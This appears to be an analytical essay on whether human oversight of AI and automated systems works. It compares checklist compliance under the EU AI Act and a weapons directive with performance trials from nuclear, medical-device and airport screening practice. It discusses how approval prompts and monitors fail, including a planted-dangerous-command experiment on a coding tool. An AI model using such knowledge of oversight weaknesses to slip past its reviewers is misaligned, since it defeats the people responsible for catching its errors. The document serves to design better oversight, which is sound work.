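The first two means do not depend on anyone watching a screen at the right moment, which is a great advantage because people monitor automation badly. A weapon that can attack only ships, in one area and for one hour, may be safer than a more flexible one with a tired supervisor. But limits set in advance depend on predictions. If a hospital ship enters the area after launch, someone must be able to see it and call off the attack. Puscas therefore considers the interface important when other forms of control fail or circumstances change.

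Some states wanted more than a person who can intervene. Switzerland proposed using interfaces to support the supervisor's "cognitive involvement", meaning she keeps thinking about the task. Suggested methods include having operators search for particular objects or prompting them to check the weapon's status. Mica Endsley, whom Puscas interviewed, thought that operators ultimately need meaningful tasks. If a prompt exists only to keep operators awake, they could come to answer it as automatically as they click "approve".

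### What would show compliance

The table below separates the main clauses that specify a feature or procedure from those that specify a result. An inspector can find a feature, such as a stop button, by examining the system. A result is something a person must be able to do or know, so the best evidence comes from watching people do it. The last column gives evidence that would be convincing, which is often more than the wording requires.

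| Clause | Condition | Feature or result | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1): effective oversight, with suitable interface tools | Causal power, epistemic access and self-control | Both | Overseers detect and correct planted faults in realistic work |
| Article 14(4)(a): understand and monitor the system | Epistemic access | Result | Overseers notice anomalies and can predict which cases the system will handle badly |
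| Article 14(4)(b): remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control | Result, but only awareness | Overseers reject wrong outputs as well as knowing about the bias |
| Article 14(4)(c): interpret the output | Epistemic access | Result | Overseers correctly explain sample outputs, including misleading ones |
| Article 14(4)(d): disregard or override | Causal power and self-control | Result | Overrides take effect, and overseers use them when the output is wrong |
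| Article 14(4)(e): intervene or stop | Causal power and self-control | Both | Overseers bring the system to a safe halt in time |
| Article 14(5): two people verify an identification | Epistemic access | Procedure | Two people check planted mismatches without seeing each other's answers |
| Directive: readily understandable interface | Epistemic access | Result | Typical operators can say what they must do and what the weapon will do next |
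| Directive: transparent feedback on status | Epistemic access | Feature | Operators under pressure correctly report the weapon's mode |
| Directive: clear procedures to activate and deactivate | Causal power and epistemic access | Feature | Operators complete the procedures in time, starting from any mode |
| Directive: realistic testing | None directly | Result, for the weapon | Tests use typical crews and count their errors with the weapon's |
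| Directive: demonstration before fielding | Causal power and epistemic access | Result | Crews hold fire when the software misclassifies a friendly aircraft |

Most of the clauses specify a result at least in part, so neither text is just a list of features. A provider could hide a stop button three menus deep and claim to satisfy Article 14(4)(e), but it would still have to show under Article 14(1) that people can oversee the system effectively. Sterz and colleagues read Article 14(1) as setting a minimum level of effectiveness for the oversight measures. Article 9 also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics they have defined in advance, and a provider could choose the share of errors that overseers catch as one of them.

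The directive has a similar safeguard. Its definition of failure includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction", so the duty to minimise failures covers a confusing console as well as a broken radar. This is a clear improvement on the approach of the Army testers who treated soldiers' performance as separate from the Patriot system's.

Both texts therefore give a conscientious assessor grounds to demand trials with real users. They are less helpful in judging whether a provider's or weapons programme's results are good enough. Suppose Anthropic's testers, most of whom approved the dangerous command, had been overseeing a high-risk system. Its provider could argue that the prompt enabled them to override the system, and a regulator could reply that their oversight was not effective. The regulator would have the better argument, but Article 14 does not specify what refusal rate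 would be enough.

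## Why meeting a list of requirements does not show that people can keep control

Without a pass mark for human performance, an assessor is likely to check what she can confirm by inspection, such as whether there is a stop button. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect assessments under the EU AI Act to fall between checklists of this kind and experiments with real overseers. Their sample checklist has three items: the overseer has been made aware of automation bias, has had adequate training, and has a stop button.

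An assessor could truthfully tick all three for a person who cannot control the system. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To control a system, a person needs several conditions to hold together at the moment something goes wrong.
2. A checklist usually records that a feature exists or that someone has carried out a duty.
3. Whether a feature works for a person depends on timing, workload, the display and the rest of the job.
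4. An assessor can therefore tick every item even though the person would lose control.

The conclusion is only that this can happen, not that it usually does.

### A worked example

Suppose a factory's checklist for the supervisor of a robot arm has four items, one for each step she must complete to prevent an injury. The percentages in the table below are invented. Each is the chance that she completes a step in time, given that she completed the one before.

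| Step | Item on the checklist | Quiet shift | Busy shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | There is a warning light ✓ | 90% | 30% |
| Understanding | A screen shows the arm's path ✓ | 90% | 90% |
| Deciding | There is a written rule for when to stop ✓ | 90% | 90% |
| Acting | There is a stop button ✓ | 90% | 90% |
| Whole sequence | Four ticks | 66% | 22% |

On a quiet shift, each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time, so she prevents the injury about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66). On a busy shift, she also loads parts with her back to the light and notices it only 30% of the time, so she prevents the injury only about 22% of the time (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.22). The equipment is the same on both shifts and meets the same four requirements.

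Improving the more reliable steps achieves little. If the factory made understanding, deciding and acting perfect, the busy supervisor would still succeed only 30% of the time, because that is how often she notices the light. Moving the light so that she notices it 60% of the time would double her overall success to about 44%. For the whole sequence to succeed 90% of the time, four equally reliable steps would each have to succeed about 97.4% of the time.

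The steps also tend to become less reliable at the same time, because a tired or hurried person notices less and thinks less clearly. If calm and hectic days are equally common, and each step succeeds 98% of the time on calm days and 82% on hectic ones, then each step succeeds 90% of the time on average. But all four steps succeed together 92% of the time on calm days and 45% on hectic ones. An inspector who visits on a calm day will overestimate how often the whole sequence succeeds when it is needed, especially if the arm is more likely to go wrong when the factory is busy.

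This calculation leaves out false alarms. A supervisor who stopped the arm every few minutes would prevent nearly every injury, but the factory would soon replace her because most of those stops would be unnecessary.

### Whether one person has to do everything

One objection is that no single person needs to meet every condition, because an organisation can divide the work among several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes oversight in several layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI system's report on one patient while a safety officer watches for a decline in the system's accuracy across many patients.

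Adding a second supervisor can help a great deal. If two supervisors each stop the arm 66% of the time, and their failures are independent, at least one of them will stop it 88% of the time. On a busy shift, when one supervisor stops it 22% of the time, adding a second would raise the figure to 39%.

But failures are often not independent. Two supervisors with their backs to the same light will both miss it, and the 14 people on the *McCain*'s bridge did not correct one another's mistake about the steering. Dividing the steps between people also adds a step, because whoever notices the danger has to tell whoever has the button. The first premise should therefore say that the team must meet all the conditions at the same time and that its members must be able to communicate in time. An assessor can still tick every item without finding out whether the team can do this.

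### How a required result becomes a tick

Article 14 and Directive 3000.09 mostly require results rather than features, but a result can get lost when someone turns the requirement into items that an auditor can check. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. In the sample checklist, this becomes a statement that the overseer "has been made aware" of it. An overseer who heard a lecture on it two years ago would satisfy the item even if she had forgotten the lecture.

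Langer and colleagues offer their items only as illustrations and say that the items need refining. The technical standards for the Act were still being developed when they wrote, so they were predicting how auditors would work. The premise is best read as a warning about a likely shortcut. Patriot's assessors had already taken that shortcut when they checked symbols and controls instead of supervision.

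### What makes the same feature work or fail

There is good evidence that a feature's value depends on the circumstances of its use. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 12 papers on oversight of automated systems. One of these, by Biondi and colleagues (2019), reports that drivers often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take over from automation. At 60 mph, a car travels almost half a mile in that time. A takeover control that works well for an attentive driver may therefore be useless to the same driver just after she has used the touch screen.

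One paper in the review found that tactile signals direct drivers' attention more effectively than sounds or images. Another found that experienced operators who monitor ships remotely are better at avoiding unnecessary interventions when several alarms sound. Saghafian and colleagues drew the papers from an existing database and did not search specifically for all research on oversight, so the review supports the general point better than it supports any particular number.

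Wrong suggestions from an automated system can mislead experts too. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses a study of radiologists in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The 27 radiologists each assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate. A hospital could correctly record that a qualified doctor had reviewed every image, even if wrong suggestions had made those reviews less accurate.

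Other parts of an operator's job also affect whether she can keep control. Even with full authority to override a system, she may hold back because she fears the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. The EDPS describes this as a lack of perceived agency. It is hard to find by inspection because her job description will state that she may override.

### Whether an unusable control was ever a control

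A defender of the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues could object that a supervisor who cannot use a button in time or understand a warning already fails one of them. On this view, the conditions are right and the assessor was wrong to tick the box.

This objection is correct. The argument is only against inferring from a list of features that the conditions are met, not against the conditions themselves. But the objection does not make the assessor's job any easier. She can verify in a minute that a button exists and is connected, but she cannot tell by looking at it whether the supervisor can stop the arm in time.

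Meeting a list of requirements does not show that people can keep control of an autonomous system. To judge that, an assessor needs to know how people perform with the system, whichever list she starts from.

### Adding usability to the list

Another response is to write a better list. If a light is badly placed, an item could require it to be in the operator's line of sight. Much of what human factors engineers have learned about displays and workload could become checklist items.

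The template in *Keeping an Eye on AI* has 28 entries, most with several parts. Four describe the task, the AI system, the people involved and the organisation around them, and the rest cover three layers of oversight, with eight entries for each. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other, a risk that a short list would probably have missed by treating two overseers as better than one.

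A longer list can therefore catch more, but Langer and colleagues point out that the possible requirements are endless. An assessor could ask in ever finer detail about matters such as an overseer's particular skills or the longest time she may work without a break. Items also interact, so a light in the overseer's line of sight may stop helping once the factory adds eleven more beside it.

Some requirements can work against control. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, and they say accountability can do either. An overseer who has to explain her decisions may pay closer attention. But if she has to file a report every time she overrides the system, she may let a doubtful output stand to avoid the paperwork. Nobody can tell from the wording of a checklist safeguard such as "Overseers must justify every override" whether it will help or hinder oversight in a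 particular office.

Meeting a requirement can be good evidence of control if the requirement is based on people's performance in a realistic trial. For example, a list could require that typical supervisors stopped the arm in time in at least 95 of 100 dangerous movements. The trial would test whether people can stop the arm in practice, which an inspection does not. The result would still go out of date if the factory changed the software or gave the supervisor a second job.

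### What checklists do well

A completed checklist does not show that the supervisor can keep control, but checklists remain useful because a missing essential item shows that she cannot. For example, if the arm has no stop button and no other means of stopping it, she cannot stop it, however alert she is.

Obvious omissions like this do occur. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in England, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Simply asking whether the advisers could change anything would have revealed this.

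Lists are also cheap and easy to enforce. Two inspectors will usually agree on whether a button exists, and a company can learn what it has to do before an inspection. Trials with people require specialists in experimental methods and may need repeating after each update or change of staff, and their results may not apply to other workplaces. Langer and colleagues worry that small businesses will struggle to comply, and that vague requirements would let almost any arrangement pass, since a company can always justify its choices afterwards.

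They suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. Combining them is sensible, but this trigger would miss the most worrying cases. The busy supervisor's checklist is clear, with all four items ticked, yet her chance of preventing an injury is 22%. It would be better to base the decision to run a test on how much harm a failure could do and how heavily the organisation relies on a person to prevent it. A checklist could come first, to rule out systems that lack a basic control, such as an arm without a stop button, before anyone pays for a test.

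### Limits that no interface can remove

People can lose control for reasons that have little to do with displays or buttons, such as when a machine acts faster than anyone can respond or many AI agents interact in ways that nobody can follow. *Keeping an Eye on AI* acknowledges that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents, and suggests that these systems may also need limits built in before deployment.

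People's misjudgment of their own abilities may also limit their control. Himmelreich (2026) argues in the philosophy talk *Humans Out of the Loop* that people who receive advice from AI systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore the advice most often when following it would help most. He proposes that people who recognise this weakness commit in advance to deferring to the system, as Odysseus had himself bound to the mast.

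Deferring to a system could make sense where it has been shown to do better, on similar cases, than the people it advises. It would be dangerous where the system makes mistakes that a person could catch. Patriot crews had in effect learned to defer to their software, which misclassified a friendly aircraft.

An assessor can tick every item on the checklist for a machine that is too fast for people to supervise, so a completed checklist does not show that they can keep control. When a check fails, a better screen may not fix the problem. If well-rested, well-trained people with a clear display still cannot respond in time, the organisation should slow the machine down, restrict what it may do or add automatic protection.

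### Green's review of 41 policies

Governments have relied on untested oversight for years. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines, court rulings and manuals from around the world. They cover tools such as software that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Green sorts them into three groups:

| Approach | Number of policies | What a person contributes |
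|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | Some involvement, or a review after the decision |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | The final decision, with freedom to overrule the software |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Authority to disagree, an understanding of the software and independent consideration of the case |

The numbers do not represent oversight policy in general. Green found the documents through legislation, academic papers and news stories, and deliberately included material on controversial American tools. Ten of the 14 policies that emphasise discretion come from that material. But regardless of these proportions, none of the policies required anyone to test how well people worked with an algorithm before a government adopted it.

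Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. An official who approves everything is enough to satisfy a rule against decisions made "solely" by software. Giving officials discretion also causes problems. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

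Requiring "meaningful" oversight does not solve the problem either. Green cites experiments in which explanations of an algorithm's output led people to trust it more, even when it was wrong. In another experiment Green cites, people found it harder to detect and correct a model's errors when the model was more transparent. An assessor who ticked "the system explains its output" could be recording a feature that made oversight worse.

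Green also argues that officials who trust oversight that does not work may adopt a poor algorithm because they expect a person to catch its mistakes, then blame that person for missing them. After facial recognition software led police in Detroit to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns against making scapegoats of overseers, because technical design decisions outside their control often cause the failures.

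### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

Green wants governments to presume that human oversight is ineffective until they have evidence that it works. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be prohibited, and for others the agency would consider how reliable the algorithm was and how much the decision depended on individual circumstances. If it still wanted people and software to decide together, it would have to show in experiments that people could oversee the algorithm as expected, and keep monitoring them afterwards.

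The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

He accepts that better design and training could improve oversight but doubts they could fix it completely. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one, and agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than the people who will check it. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Policies also require both the consistency of fixed rules and the flexibility of human judgment, which conflict.

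A 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling illustrates the conflict. The court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS, and upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. Green replies that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change sentences, and that allowing it to do so raises all the worries about error that led the court to insist on judges' discretion.

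His last reason for doubt is moral. Even an overseer who corrected every mistake could not make an unjust use of an algorithm just. She might make that use harder to oppose, because critics could no longer point to the algorithm's errors. Making the system easier to use would not solve this problem, and testing how well people perform would not reveal it.

### Replies to Green

Sterz and colleagues agree that the evidence on oversight is mixed but warn against rejecting oversight outright. They cite cases in which people caught automated errors. In one, which Green also acknowledges, child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many mistaken risk scores.

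One proposed way of dividing the work avoids asking people to check every answer. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this has made people and software more accurate together. Experiments on approval screens, such as the one by Hossain and colleagues, suggest that people can catch considerably more problems when the screen shows the relevant facts.

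Much of Green's evidence concerns people who try to improve on a statistical prediction, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. This is unusually hard because nobody knows the right answer at the time. A supervisor who sees a robot arm swing towards a worker does not have to predict better than an algorithm. Green's review is therefore a strong reason to demand proof that oversight works, but a weaker reason to expect every kind of oversight to fail.

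Later research has not settled the matter. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. This should make both sides more cautious about applying such results to ordinary jobs.

Like Green, several later publications do not assume that human oversight works. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works, and warns that without such assessment, oversight could leave people worse off. The EDPS proposes that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives at the Bank of England and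 the Financial Stability Board consider checks on individual outputs inadequate for managing generative AI. They want financial firms to make someone responsible for the whole process.

Green's burden of proof seems right for deciding how much to rely on an overseer. A factory need not remove her before it has that evidence, since an untested stop button may still save someone. But until it has shown that she can stop the arm in time, it should not use her presence to justify running the arm faster or removing a safety barrier.

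### Relationships between people

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026) argues that much of this debate focuses on the link between one person and a machine, when relationships between people better explain the quality of oversight. She accepts that design features can help, but rejects the idea that experts have a fixed stock of knowledge that they apply to whatever system they oversee. Drawing on work by the organisational researchers Pakarinen and Huising, she argues that people develop and maintain expertise by working with one another.

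Three relationships matter most in her account, the first being the one between the professionals who use a system. Banks worries that confident AI outputs will discourage them from asking colleagues for advice, and that they will become less tolerant of criticism. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. The study looked at general AI use, so it makes her worry plausible but does not show that professional overseers consult each other less.

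She also stresses the relationship between users and developers. Users know how the work is actually done and developers know how the system behaves, so neither group can design good oversight alone. The Patriot case supports this point because a better relationship between the system's testers and operators might have given the crews a reason to doubt a symbol on the screen.

The third relationship is with the people a decision affects. A university applicant who could see his grades would notice at once if someone had uploaded the wrong ones, but he would also need to reach someone willing to correct them.

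Banks's account strengthens the case against checklists, because inspecting a product does not show whether its users talk to each other. Uber's move from two people in each test car to one, for example, did not change the brakes or steering. Adding relationships to the list would not help much, because an assessor can confirm that users and developers meet every month but would have to attend the meetings to learn whether anyone mentions the system's faults.

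It is less clear that relationships matter more than the interface. The *McCain*'s crew talked to each other and responded as a team, but they were responding to a failure that had not happened. A programmer who works alone with a coding agent may have no colleague to ask, so the interface has to do more.

Researchers could compare the two explanations by giving some overseers a better display, some a colleague to consult, some both and some neither, then counting the faults each group caught. The result would probably depend on the time available, since a colleague's advice is more useful to an admissions officer with a week to decide than to a supervisor with a second and a half.

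## Nuclear control rooms and medical devices: testing whether users can do the job

Some industries already test people together with their equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects companies to show that crews can run a new control room, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects evidence that patients and nurses can use a risky medical device safely. Airports test baggage screeners during their ordinary shifts. Assessors of AI oversight could borrow from all three methods, though each misses some kinds of failure.

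### Three checks on a control room

*Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), usually called NUREG-0711, describes how the NRC's staff review the human side of a nuclear plant's design. It includes three checks that the company carries out and the NRC then reviews.

Task support verification compares the control room with a list of what operators need for each task. The company records a discrepancy if a display is missing or lacks the necessary range or precision. It also records any display or control that no task requires, because clutter can distract operators from the ones they need.

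Design verification checks the displays and controls against design guidelines on features such as labels, colours and alarms. A single departure from a guideline counts as a discrepancy, even if the design follows that guideline everywhere else.

Both checks are thorough checklists. On the *McCain*, task support verification would have confirmed that the console displayed which station had control of the steering, and design verification might have identified the small type as a problem. But neither check involves watching how a sailor responds when the wheel stops working.

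Integrated system validation involves watching crews work through simulated events in a replica of the control room. The company has to set the pass marks beforehand. The NRC's *Attachment 65001.23*, a procedure for inspectors, calls validation the most important of the checks and says it covers aspects of the design that cannot be assessed by analysis alone.

The NRC has rules to stop companies from making the test too easy. The scenarios must include accidents, failed displays and a sudden rush of signals after a quiet period. Some must require the crew to monitor an automatic system that matters for safety, which is the task the Army assumed Patriot crews could do. Others should provoke mistakes to show whether the crew can recover. Companies may not rely too heavily on familiar "textbook" accidents.

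Participants must resemble the plant's real operators and have similar training. Companies may not use their own designers, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews known to perform well. The people running the test must not have worked on the design.

A pass mark can come from an engineering calculation, performance in one or more existing control rooms, or expert judgment. The company must justify the pass mark and resolve any failure before the NRC accepts the design.

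### Two crews and a 15-minute deadline

NuScale Power, which designs small reactors, wanted six licensed operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room. According to *Human Factors Engineering*, the NRC's evaluation of the design, existing rules would have required 12 operators at the controls. NuScale therefore had to test crews to show that fewer people could do the work.

NuScale had fixed nearly all the discrepancies from the first two checks before its validation in 2018. Yet in one scenario, both crews failed a criterion that gave them 15 minutes to declare the level of an emergency. The NRC's staff investigated and found that the safety display contained all the information the crews needed for the declaration, according to *Audit Summary Report for the Regulatory Audit of NuScale Power, LLC* (Chowdhury, 2019).

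The failure did not endanger the simulated plant, because the operators and the reactor's design dealt with the underlying event. NuScale blamed the failure partly on artificial features of the test. But the staff worried that in a more serious event, a crew might be unable to carry out the emergency plan as required.

The staff concluded that the display was not the cause and accepted NuScale's proposal of better training. They based this conclusion on a comparison of the display with a wall chart of emergency levels. The comparison showed that the information was present and sufficient, but not that a busy crew could bridge the gulf of evaluation by finding the information and putting it together in 15 minutes. Training may still have been the right answer, since experience at existing plants suggests that it helps with such failures.

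NuScale did not retest the crews after extra training. The staff thought a retest would have little value because both crews would know that the declaration mattered. New crews would have avoided this problem, but NuScale would have had to find and train them. The staff also pointed out that training is the job of the company that will run the plant.

The audit also warns against judging time margins as ratios. If an operator has 60 seconds and takes 40, she has only 20 seconds to spare, even though a margin of one third sounds comfortable.

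### What control room validation costs and misses

Validation is slow and expensive. For Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, four crews worked through scenarios on a simulator over four months. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection of Westinghouse Electric Company Report Number 99900404/2015-201* (2016) says the two earlier checks had found relatively few discrepancies for the large number of displays and controls they covered.

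The people observing the crews also need training. In a pilot test, Westinghouse's observers were so anxious not to intrude that they stayed out of the controls area and sometimes watched through binoculars. They seemed to focus more on how well the operators performed than on how well the control room supported them. The NRC's inspectors raised this with the company and found no significant problems with the observers in the later tests.

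Operators know they are being tested, so they may try harder than usual. NUREG-0711 recognises this and tells companies to allow a margin of error, because performance in a real plant may vary more. It also notes that a simulator may leave out conflicts between productivity and safety. Shutting down a simulated reactor loses no money, so a crew may do it more readily than it would at work.

Testing also covers rare events poorly. Testers can simulate an accident that has never happened, but only if somebody has thought of it, and four crews can work through only a limited number of scenarios.

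After a plant opens, the NRC expects its owner to monitor performance, for example during simulator training, and to validate modifications that could significantly change operators' tasks or workload. Minor changes may not need validation, and the owner is not expected to repeat the full validation periodically. NUREG-0711 warns that many small modifications can leave a control room with inconsistent equipment and operators who lack training on it. Patriot's upgrades accumulated similarly.

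The NRC can also accept a company's process before the company has a finished control room to test. In its review of NuScale's newer US460 design, the NRC found reasonable assurance that the final design would comply, although the human factors design was not yet complete. Later checks on the finished control room are therefore more important.

### Watching people use a medical device

The FDA's method concentrates on critical tasks, which the agency defines as tasks that could cause serious harm if the user does them incorrectly or not at all. Harm includes compromised medical care, so failing to give a treatment can count, as can giving an overdose.

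Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, the manufacturer defines success for each critical task, then watches at least 15 people from each distinct user group use the final version of the device. A device for children, adult patients and nurses would need at least 45 participants, which is one reason the cost of testing rises quickly. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in rare cases, such as when they are the only people who will service the device.

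Test conditions should be realistic. If most users will get no training, the participants should get none either. If users will get training, the manufacturer should train the participants and then wait between an hour and several days before the test, because people forget. A home dialysis machine may need testing in a home, since testing in a conference room could give misleading results. For a defibrillator that members of the public use in an emergency, only each participant's first attempt is relevant.

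Testers then have to find out why each error happened. They record "close calls", in which a participant makes a mistake but corrects it in time, and interview every participant afterwards using neutral questions. Interviews cannot replace observation, because some people make several errors without noticing any.

The FDA gives the hypothetical example of a device that delivers fluids into a patient's vein. In a test, three participants start to purge the tubing while it is still connected to the patient. In interviews, they say the purge options on the screen confused them. Two others who made no error report the same confusion. Checking only that the device had a purge function would not have revealed this problem. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the mistake.

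Other errors have little to do with the screen. In another of the FDA's examples, people testing a blood glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning and understand the risk of infection, but say "that's just not how I do it". Moving the warning or printing it in red would probably not persuade them to use the wipe.

The FDA is stricter than the NRC was with NuScale about promises of better training. If participants make errors on critical tasks and the manufacturer proposes more training or clearer instructions, it has to provide data showing that the change reduces the risk enough.

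However, the FDA uses these tests to find problems, not to measure how often errors occur, and it chose 15 participants as a practical minimum for that purpose. The guidance cites Faulkner (2003), a study of 60 people using software. Random groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and every group found at least 90%, while one group of five found only 55%. The FDA acknowledges that real devices differ and that subtle problems may need more participants. Even a test that finds most types of error does not show that users avoid them nine times out of ten.

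Participants in medical device tests know that someone is watching, as operators do in a control room simulator. The tests should include rare but dangerous situations, though the FDA acknowledges that manufacturers can find these difficult to identify.

When a manufacturer changes a device already on sale, it must consider how the change affects users, but it can limit any new test to the affected tasks. In June 2026, FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) described a new step in deciding what to send the agency. Even if a device has critical tasks, the manufacturer considers whether it should submit test data, given the interface's complexity, its history of use and the adequacy of existing safeguards. RAPS's *FDA provides additional examples clarity in human factors guidance* reports that the FDA discusses modified devices whose safeguards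 remain effective. The new step could spare companies some needless tests, but a familiar screen is weak evidence that users can still do the job if a software update has changed what they must notice.

### False threats in real baggage

Airports can measure how well screeners detect weapons during their normal work. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it.

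Each trial takes seconds, so airports can run many. At one European airport, 728 screeners responded to almost 1.2 million projected threats over four years. Individual scores became reasonably reliable after about 100 projections if the images were difficult enough. The scores also predicted results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

Continuous measurement can reveal changes that a short test would miss. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of projection data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when screeners were busy. It dropped by 2% at first, then faster as the shift went on. The European Union limits screeners to inspecting images for 20 minutes at a time, although the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says little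 is known about how performance changes over time.

Screeners know that some threats are planted, but not which ones, so they have good reason to take each one seriously. This largely solves the problem of people behaving differently during a test. But people detect more targets when targets are more common, so the measured detection rate might fall if the airport stopped planting threats.

Collecting the images is probably the main expense. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library that represents the items screeners have to find. Scores are a poor measure of whether screeners would find a new type of bomb that is not in the library. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial, so a screener could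 learn to recognise the edited picture instead of the weapon.

An airport also needs to record false alarms, because a screener who stopped every bag would get a perfect score.

Projection continues after an airport installs new scanners or changes its shifts, so the airport can use the scores to check whether detection has changed. This works only if the airport keeps the library up to date.

### How many trials show a 90% detection rate

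Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an overseer catches at least 90% of dangerous actions. If her true rate were exactly 90%, her chance of catching *n* planted dangers in a row would be 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times. To be 95% confident that her rate is higher, the regulator needs a perfect run that would happen no more than 5% of the time at a true rate of 90%:

*0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9) = 28.4.*

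She therefore has to catch 29 out of 29. If she misses one, she needs 46 trials in total, and if she misses two, she needs 61. The regulator should fix the number of trials and permitted misses beforehand, because an overseer who can keep adding trials until she passes has a better chance of passing by luck.

The same calculation shows how little a perfect result from a small test would establish.

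| Trials, all successful | Where a sample of this size appears | Success rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | NuScale's crews in the emergency scenario | At least 22% |
| 4 | Westinghouse's crews, if each ran a scenario once | At least 47% |
| 15 | The FDA's minimum for one group of users | At least 82% |
| 29 | The target in this example | At least 90% |
| 100 | Projected threats for a reasonably reliable individual score | At least 97% |
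| 299 | A stricter target | At least 99% |

A test with only a few crews can provide strong evidence that a design is bad, but very little evidence that it is good. If crews normally met NuScale's deadline 90% of the time, two independent crews would both miss it in only 1% of tests, so the failure of both crews was strong evidence of a problem.

Most overseers who catch 95% of dangers would also fail a test that requires a perfect run, since each has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. To give such an overseer about an 80% chance of passing, the regulator would need roughly 180 trials and could allow up to 11 misses.

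These figures assume that the trials are independent. Trials with the same person usually are not, because someone who misunderstands one warning will probably misunderstand the next. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* measures how similar one person's results are. If ten people do ten trials each and *r* is 0.3, their 100 trials are equivalent to only about 27 independent ones, which is too few even if nobody misses anything.

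The right test also depends on whether the regulator is asking about one person or a whole group. Twenty-nine trials with one careful supervisor don't show how well the colleague who takes over at night would do. To learn about supervisors in general, the regulator would do better to test many of them a few times each.

If the regulator also wants to show that an overseer lets through at least 90% of harmless actions, the overseer must make another 29 correct decisions in a row on harmless cases.

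Waiting for real dangers would usually take far too long. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the regulator would have to follow about 29,000 actions to see 29 dangerous ones, and would also have to recognise any that the overseer missed.

### Applying the tests to overseers of AI

Researchers have begun to propose performance tests for people who oversee AI. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes studies in which overseers would monitor an AI system for a set period. Testers would record whether the overseers detected bad outputs, stepped in when necessary and correctly overrode wrong decisions. These studies would resemble integrated system validation, except that participants would monitor an AI system instead of a reactor.

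*VITAL* (November 2026) made a similar proposal for AI agents used in drug development and clinical trials. The framework treats human review as one of the controls in a workflow, so a company has to test it like any other control. Automation bias, heavy workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step could all weaken the review. *VITAL* calls for directly evaluating when the review happens, how well it works and how it can fail.

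Both works are proposals and include no trials of overseers. Anthropic ran the experiment closest to threat image projection, replacing a routine command in a coding tool with a dangerous one. Each of the 1,053 testers saw only one such command, so the result is a good estimate for the group but provides almost no information about any individual.

An employer could extend this method to ordinary work. Suppose a programmer answers 100 approval prompts a day, and the employer plants one dangerous command each day. Even if she caught every one, she would need 29 working days, or almost six weeks, to show a 90% detection rate. The tool would have to block the planted commands even if she approved them. The employer would also need to vary the commands and make them look like the agent's own, for the same reason that airports need realistic images.

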